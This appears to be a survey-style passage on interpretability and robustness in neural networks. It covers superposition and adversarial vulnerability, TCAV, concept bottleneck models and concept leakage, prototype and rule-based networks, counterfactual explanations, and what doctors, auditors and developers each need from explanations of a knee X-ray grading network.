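Sparse attributions don't show whether a network's internal features are distinct. When a layer stores features in superposition, their directions overlap, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and the attacker can change any feature by up to 0.05. A direct change to the target feature raises its reading by only 0.05, but changing the other 100, each in the direction that raises the target's reading, adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

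Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became easier to attack as they stored more features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the relationship in both directions, using toy networks that store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training the networks adversarially reduced superposition.

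In real image networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ImageNet networks with different levels of robustness. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations better. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and know of no other explanation. Another plausible explanation is that a robust network may ignore many faint patterns and so have fewer features to reconstruct, whether or not those features overlap.

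A second result fits their account better, since an attack that works through many overlapping features should activate more latents. In the network's last stage, ordinary images activated about 126 latents on average, and images altered by a multi-step attack activated about 351. Images altered by a one-step attack activated only 128, however, so not all attacks cause the increase.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps to predict what attacks would look like. In an artificial task, they forced a network to represent more classes than it had dimensions. The most damaging changes to the input had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the predicted ones, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Attacks also transferred between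 networks that arranged their features similarly. Transferred attacks succeeded 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced similar arrangements and 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated.

They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and varied the number of dimensions just before the output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how each successful attack would affect the scores of the eight classes other than the original and new labels.

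| Dimensions | Accuracy | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

With ten dimensions, attacks still succeeded, but the overlaps explained little about them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary. The averaging classifier supports the claim that it is not necessary, because almost every attack on it succeeds even though it stores a single number and so has no overlapping features. Stevinson and colleagues also got high correlations without a built-in bottleneck by using heavy weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that made the networks use fewer dimensions. The correlation rose from 0.14 with the mildest penalty to 0.79 with the heaviest.

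Packing many features into few dimensions makes them harder to read and may also make the network easier to attack. Keeping features distinct may improve both readability and robustness, but it requires more dimensions. Compression alone doesn't reliably make a network robust. Later tests of the variational bottleneck showed that it had seemed more robust than it was because it had been tested with weak attacks.

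*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, reports that sparse connections and distinct neurons don't always go together. It cites one study in which removing many of a network's weights made its neurons no easier to interpret, and another in which the neurons left after compression were more interpretable. It also cites attacks that exploit polysemantic neurons.

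The type of attack used in training also matters. Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in networks trained against Euclidean attacks, while Lunk and colleagues found that this training doesn't make gradients sparser. If both are right, robust training can make internal features more distinct without reducing the number of pixels the network uses.

### When robustness requires more complexity

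In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) argues that robust classifiers may have to be more complex than ordinary ones. In his first example, each of many inputs is 1 or −1 and matches the label 51% of the time. The sign of the inputs' sum predicts the label very accurately, but an attacker who can shift each input by up to a half can easily flip it. Rounding each input to 1 or −1 before adding makes the attack harmless.

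The majority vote in the table of small classifiers also depends on rounding. Its 901 inputs typically give the correct label a lead of about 180. Without rounding, an attacker who shifts each input by 0.2 could change their sum by about 180, enough to succeed about half the time. No weighted sum of the raw inputs is robust in Nakkiran's example, so Chalasani and colleagues' result about weighted sums can't be generalized into a rule that robust classifiers are simpler.

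Rounding adds very little complexity, but Nakkiran's second example requires much more. The input is a long string of zeros and ones and one extra number, and the label is the answer to a very hard calculation on the string. The extra number also encodes the answer, but so faintly that an attacker can erase it. An ordinary classifier can read the answer from that number, while a robust classifier has to do the calculation, which can take exponentially longer as the string grows. Nakkiran acknowledges that real images are unlikely to contain a problem this hard, but the example proves that robustness can require far more computation.

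Robustness can therefore make a network efficient in one way and inefficient in another. A robust image classifier might use fewer pixels but need more steps to process them, because it can't rely on faint patterns as shortcuts. Its attribution map would be cleaner, but its circuits could be larger and harder to follow. To compare the efficiency of two networks, a tester would have to measure both how many pixels each one uses and how many steps it needs.

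Nakkiran also disagrees with Tsipras and colleagues about why robust networks are usually less accurate. In the example Tsipras and colleagues give, the data make it impossible for a classifier to be both robust and highly accurate. Nakkiran assumes that a classifier can be both on images, since people seem to be, and suggests that current networks may be too simple. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues showed that such patterns do predict labels in standard datasets. It remains open whether the patterns contain information about the label that a more capable classifier couldn't get from visible features.

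### Robust training and confidence

The evidence that robust training improves calibration comes mainly from comparing existing networks. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compares 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary counterparts on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Most of the ordinary networks were extremely overconfident, especially when they were wrong. The robust networks were less confident, and they were better calibrated when the images differed slightly from the training data.

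Guo and colleagues' account of overconfidence suggests that robustness and calibration may improve together because of how the network is trained. Adversarial training keeps supplying difficult examples, so the network may never reach the late stage of training in which it mainly becomes more confident. An engineer could also improve calibration by adjusting the temperature, which doesn't make the predictions more robust.

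The benefit may not extend to unfamiliar attacks. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* reports that the robust networks overfit to attacks like those used in training and performed about as well as ordinary networks on other attacks. The artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues shows another possible drawback. A classifier that learns to use only the strong input has the same 95% chance of being right every time, so its confidence can't be used to identify its mistakes, whereas the averaging classifier's confidence could be on ordinary data.

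Testing all three properties directly on the same networks would be fairly easy. Lunk et al. and Gorton and Lewis both used ImageNet networks from the same public collection, trained against attacks of different sizes. Someone could measure robustness, gradient sparsity, autoencoder reconstruction and calibration on each network, then check whether these measures still vary together among networks trained against the same type of attack.

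## Which explanation methods serve which definition

An explanation method can serve a definition by measuring the defining property in a finished network or by producing that property through the network's design and training. Post-hoc methods can only measure the property, while built-in methods can do both.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* sorts built-in methods into five families by the form of their explanations: scores for the inputs, simple mathematical functions, concepts, prototypes, and rules. "Self-interpretable" there means only that the interpretability is built in. Such a network outputs an explanation with each prediction, but it need not track its own limits or errors.

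### Testing a finished network for a concept

People think in concepts such as "striped" rather than in the pixels that attributions score. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a post-hoc method that measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to a concept the user chooses.

The user collects images of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. A simple linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart from their activations in one layer. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, v, then stands for "striped". For each photograph of a zebra, TCAV calculates

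S = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the list of activations in that layer and ∇h(a) is the gradient of the zebra score h with respect to them. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

Suppose the layer has two neurons and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph gets a score of 1.

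Any set of images, even a random one, gives some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a misleading result that the concept "dotted" mattered for zebras.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" checks TCAV against a known answer, using four networks trained on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different share of wrong captions for each network. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely followed these results. In a second experiment, 50 people looked at saliency maps from two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly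 identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

This is one of the few tests of whether people learn anything from an explanation, and the maps failed it. But Kim and colleagues did not describe a similar test of TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better with TCAV scores than with the maps.

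Researchers also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease in retinal scans from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. This fitted its frequent mistake of giving grade 1 cases a grade 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight, but TCAV can't do this.

### Building the concepts in

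Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made concepts part of the network, so that a user can change them. Their networks have the form

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g predicts a short list of concepts from the input x, and f predicts the label ŷ from that list alone. One network grades arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can set that concept to "absent" and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that they improved accuracy substantially.

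Training requires examples with human-labelled concepts. Engineers can train f and g independently, with f learning from the true concepts; train g first and then train f on g's predictions; or train both jointly to minimise the label error plus λ times the concept error. The table shows the errors on 36,369 X-rays and on 11,788 bird photographs, which cover 200 species and are labelled with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

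| Training | Error in X-ray grade (root mean square) | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, g first | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce performance. This is a favourable case, because radiologists use the same ten signs to assign the grade, so the list leaves out little. On birds, joint training closed most of the performance gap, perhaps because it lets the network adjust its concepts to suit the task.

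Koh and colleagues also tested whether linear classifiers could find the concepts in an ordinary network's activations. The classifiers got 9.3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 3.1% for the joint bottleneck. On X-rays, the classifiers did hardly better with a self-explaining network like Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's, which learns its own concepts. TCAV also relies on a linear classifier to find the concept, so it may have the same problem.

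Editing a concept in a model shows how the model's prediction would change, but not how the patient's disease would respond to the same change. If swelling is correlated with arthritis, a network can use it to predict the arthritis grade, but reducing the swelling won't cure the arthritis.

### When concepts leak

A concept's score can carry more information than the concept itself. Researchers call this leakage, and Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it with mutual information. A concept leaks information about the task if

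I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's score for it and Y is the label. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

One of their experiments uses two concepts and a label that is "yes" if at least one of them is present. Suppose the network scores the first concept 0.9 whenever it is present, 0.4 when only the second is present, and 0.1 when neither is. Rounded to yes or no, the score is always right about the first concept. But the unrounded score also reveals the label exactly, since anything above 0.25 means "yes". If the concepts are independent and each is present half the time, knowing whether the first concept is present gives 0.31 bits of information about the label, while knowing the score gives 0.81.

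Now suppose a user who knows that the first concept is absent corrects its score from 0.4 to 0. If f relied on that score alone, the label wrongly changes from "yes" to "no", because the correction, though accurate, erased the hint about the second concept. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that corrections can reduce the accuracy of leaky models.

This could be dangerous in medicine. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. The model may learn to encode an estimate of the spread in the aggressiveness score, where a doctor can neither see nor correct it.

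Accurate concepts don't rule out leakage, so a tester has to look for it separately. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one classifier on the true concepts and another on the network's concept scores, then compares how well they predict the label. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts. That measure can miss leakage in a weak model, whose accuracy may stay below this limit even with the leaked information.

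Leakage also undermines the claim that concept bottlenecks are efficient. Ten neurons can hold far more than ten yes-or-no answers if their values aren't rounded. Rounding the concepts before predicting the label is an ad hoc information bottleneck, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

Researchers disagree about whether all leakage is bad. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concept lists are usually incomplete. If the list omits "scales", for example, a network may be unable to recognise reptiles, and some leakage can restore its accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga also reports that leaky models still respond well to corrections if engineers train them to predict the label accurately when users have corrected every concept. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* accepts well-controlled leakage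 about the task but not leakage between concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga adds that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse the prediction with the right answer. If f receives only yes-or-no concepts, they fully determine its prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. The defence of leakage is convincing on accuracy and corrections, but a user who wants to know why the network chose a label still loses part of the explanation.

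### Prototypes and rules

A prototype network compares each input with typical examples that it learned in training. Chen and others published a well-known one in 2019. The network turns the input into a representation z and measures its squared distance d² from each prototype. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, a common similarity score is

log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

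where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.40 and one of 4 scores 0.22. The prediction is a weighted sum of these scores. Training periodically replaces each prototype with the nearest real example, so the network can show the user an actual X-ray, or part of one, that resembles the patient's.

However, the resemblance is only between representations, and Engstrom and colleagues showed how misleading that can be in an ordinary network. A prototype network built on such representations could match a knee X-ray to another that no radiologist would consider similar. The explanation would correctly describe the calculation, but the user would not know what the two images had in common.

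Rule-based networks either replace ordinary neurons with logical operations or are trained towards behaviour that a rule can describe. Strict yes-or-no logic gives no gradient to train on, so these networks use degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In one version, "A and B" is A × B, "A or B" is A + B − A × B, and "not A" is 1 − A. If "bone spurs" is 0.9 true and "narrow joint space" is 0.8 true, then "both" is 0.72 true. Another version uses the smaller of the two values, 0.8, so the same rule can give different results in different networks.

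Long rules are hard to train in the first version because it multiplies the truth values of their conditions. If twenty conditions are each half true, the product is about one in a million, which leaves almost no gradient. Some newer designs use logarithms to turn the multiplication into addition.

A rule may also misdescribe the network it came from. One approach rounds each neuron's output to 0 or 1, lists the results in a truth table and converts the table into a formula. But the network itself doesn't round, so a neuron that outputs 0.55 passes on 0.55 where the formula uses 1, and the two can disagree. Neural decision trees can have a related problem when they send each input down every branch with some probability. If the more likely branch gets 70% at each of three steps, the most likely path accounts for only 34% of the prediction, and a user who reads only that path misses the rest.

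Rules for images also need inputs that people can understand, because a rule about single pixels is meaningless to a person. The survey describes networks that instead build rules from concepts or prototypes. These rules are only as trustworthy as the concepts or prototypes they use.

### Do built-in methods match opaque networks?

On tabular data, such as patient records, recent evidence is fairly encouraging but indirect. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. The best methods for predicting numbers were explainable boosting machines, which mainly add up a separate function of each input, and methods that search for a short formula. No method was consistently best at classification. Methods that explicitly optimise for a sparse structure took significantly longer to train.

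Billa and colleagues compared these methods only with one another, so their results don't show whether interpretable models are less accurate than deep networks, or by how much. They cite a study by Kruschel and others that found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though it focused on additive models. Tan and colleagues' DeepIn also performed about as well as ordinary networks, but it was too large to read when applied to images.

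The evidence is less favourable for complex images and text. Some concept models avoid human labelling by having a language model propose the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks in their own developers' tests. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, often match opaque networks. They represent each concept with long lists of numbers instead of a single score, and Parisini and colleagues conclude that extra information in these lists is the main reason for the accuracy. Gao and colleagues' sparse language models reach ordinary accuracy without relying on such extra information, but they need far more computation.

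So built-in methods can probably match the accuracy of opaque networks when the inputs are already meaningful or experts can list nearly everything that matters. Otherwise, a claim of equal accuracy is a reason to check whether some information affects the prediction without appearing in the explanation.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Users who can't change the network can still ask what would have changed its output. In 2017, Wachter and others proposed explaining a decision by finding the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different one:

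minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the altered one, d is the distance between them and y′ is the output the user wants. The result is called a counterfactual explanation.

Suppose a lender approves a loan if 3 × income − 2 × debt is at least 6, with both amounts in tens of thousands of pounds. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £30,000 scores 3. If the size of a change is the sum of the changes in income and debt, the smallest change that would get the loan approved is earning £10,000 more. If the size is the Euclidean length, the smallest change is earning about £6,900 more and owing about £4,600 less. Both answers are correct, so the choice of distance partly determines the explanation, much as the choice of baseline does for attributions.

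Finding an adversarial example is almost the same problem as finding a counterfactual, but the two changes differ in what they mean outside the network. An adversarial change is too slight to affect the right answer, so the new output is a mistake. A useful counterfactual changes something that a person can recognise and perhaps act on, such as a loan applicant's income. The new output may well be right, since an applicant who earns more is a safer borrower.

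The formula does not enforce this difference. For an ordinary image network, the smallest change that alters the label is usually invisible, so the counterfactual explanation is an adversarial example. The explanation "The network would have called this knee healthy if thousands of pixels had been very slightly lighter or darker" is true, but it does not help a doctor.

One way around this is to search only among plausible images. Another is to change concepts instead of pixels, as Koh and colleagues do with their bottleneck to give explanations such as "if the model had not detected a narrow joint space, it would not have predicted severe arthritis". A third is to use a more robust network, which made altered images recognisable in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments. Pixel counterfactuals therefore seem to help people only when the network is reliable.

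Counterfactuals also measure reliability. When a counterfactual can have any label other than the original, the size of the smallest input change that produces one is robustness as Etmann and colleagues define it. A search that misses this smallest change overstates robustness, just as a weak adversarial attack does.

### The methods set against the definitions

The table shows whether each method measures a property, produces it or does neither. Where a cell names no study, the entry follows from how the method works.

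| Method | Reliability | Feature efficiency | Self-cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Partly measures it: Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient detects sensitivity to small enough changes | Partly measures it: Chalasani and colleagues use the sparsity of maps, which covers inputs but not internal features | Neither |
| Concept directions (TCAV) | Neither, though Kim and colleagues saw unusual scores on adversarial images in a small test | Neither: it tests only concepts that the user proposes | Neither |
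| Concept bottlenecks | May produce it: Koh and colleagues report more robustness to some shifts in the data | Produces it, unless the concepts leak, as Parisini and colleagues describe | Produces it for the last step, with the same exception |
| Prototype networks | Neither: Engstrom and colleagues' result suggests that matches can mislead | Produces it if the prototypes are few | Produces it for the last step, which adds up the similarities shown |
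| Rule-based networks | Neither | Produces it when training favours short rules, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* describes | Produces it if the network computes the stated rule without rounding |
| Self-explaining networks | Produces stable explanations in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's tests | Produces it for the last step | Produces an exact report of the last step |
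| Counterfactuals | Measures it, by Etmann and colleagues' definition | Neither | Neither |
| Sparse autoencoders | Neither | Partly measures it: Korznikov and colleagues found that they can miss most features | Neither, though Li and colleagues used them to score self-reports |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Neither, though Gao and colleagues predicted a failure from a circuit | Produces it: Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller | Neither |
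| Calibrated confidence | Measures it only for inputs like the test data: the averaging classifier for Tsipras and colleagues' task is calibrated but easy to fool | Neither | Produces the weaker form, as with Guo and colleagues' temperature scaling |
| Self-reports | Neither | Neither | Sometimes produces it: Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 described 59% of influential cues |

Few of these methods make predictions more reliable. Adversarial training and randomized smoothing do, but neither is an explanation method, so an engineer who needs all three properties has to combine techniques. The built-in methods mostly explain only the last step of a prediction. In a concept bottleneck or a prototype network, a deep network still turns pixels into concepts or representations, and the survey suggests examining that part with post-hoc methods.

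### One X-ray network, three users

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) distinguishes the people affected by a decision, the professionals who use the system and the developers who build it, because they need explanations for different purposes. A doctor, an auditor and a developer would likewise ask different questions about a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays.

The doctor wants to know whether to accept the grade for one patient. She can learn from calibrated confidence how often such grades are right, and a concept bottleneck shows her which signs the network detected and lets her correct them. A prototype network can show her knees similar to the patient's. An attribution map can direct her to part of the image, but she can't safely infer from it how the grade would change if the image were different.

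Even a correct attribution may be incomplete. Camburu shows that a prediction often has more than one valid explanation in terms of its inputs. Suppose the network reports severe arthritis if it finds either bone spurs or a narrow joint space, and this patient has both. Shapley values give each sign half the credit. A method that finds the smallest set of inputs sufficient for the prediction could name either sign alone. A doctor who is told only "bone spurs" might expect a lower grade without them, but the grade would stay the same.

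A written explanation would be the easiest for a doctor to read, but she would have little reason to trust it. Camburu found that a model trained to explain its answers in words produced a significant number of contradictory explanations, such as claiming both that a picture contains a dog and that it doesn't. Either the explanations are unfaithful or the model's reasoning is flawed, and a doctor who sees only one of the explanations would not notice the contradiction.

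The auditor has to decide whether a hospital should use the network. Adversarial tests and the distance between images and their counterfactuals show how easily the network's grades change. TCAV can test whether the network responds to something irrelevant, such as a mark that one hospital's machine leaves on its images, but only if the auditor thinks to test for it.

High accuracy on held-out data can hide this type of problem. Camburu describes a dataset in which pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die because doctors had treated them faster and more attentively. A network could learn that asthma lowers the risk of death and still score well on more data from the same hospitals. An auditor would easily spot that rule in a short list of rules, but not in a confidence score.

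The developer wants to find the cause of an error and fix it. TCAV can point to a sign that the network overweights, as it did for the retinal scans, and a circuit can show which components use that sign. Leakage tests show whether a concept score contains information other than the concept. The developer can also use explanations that would be too unreliable for the doctor. In a study by Ribeiro and others that Camburu describes, people with no expertise in machine learning used explanations of an untrustworthy text classifier to identify words to remove from its training data. A developer can retrain the classifier without those words and check whether it improves, but a doctor has to decide about the patient without such a test.
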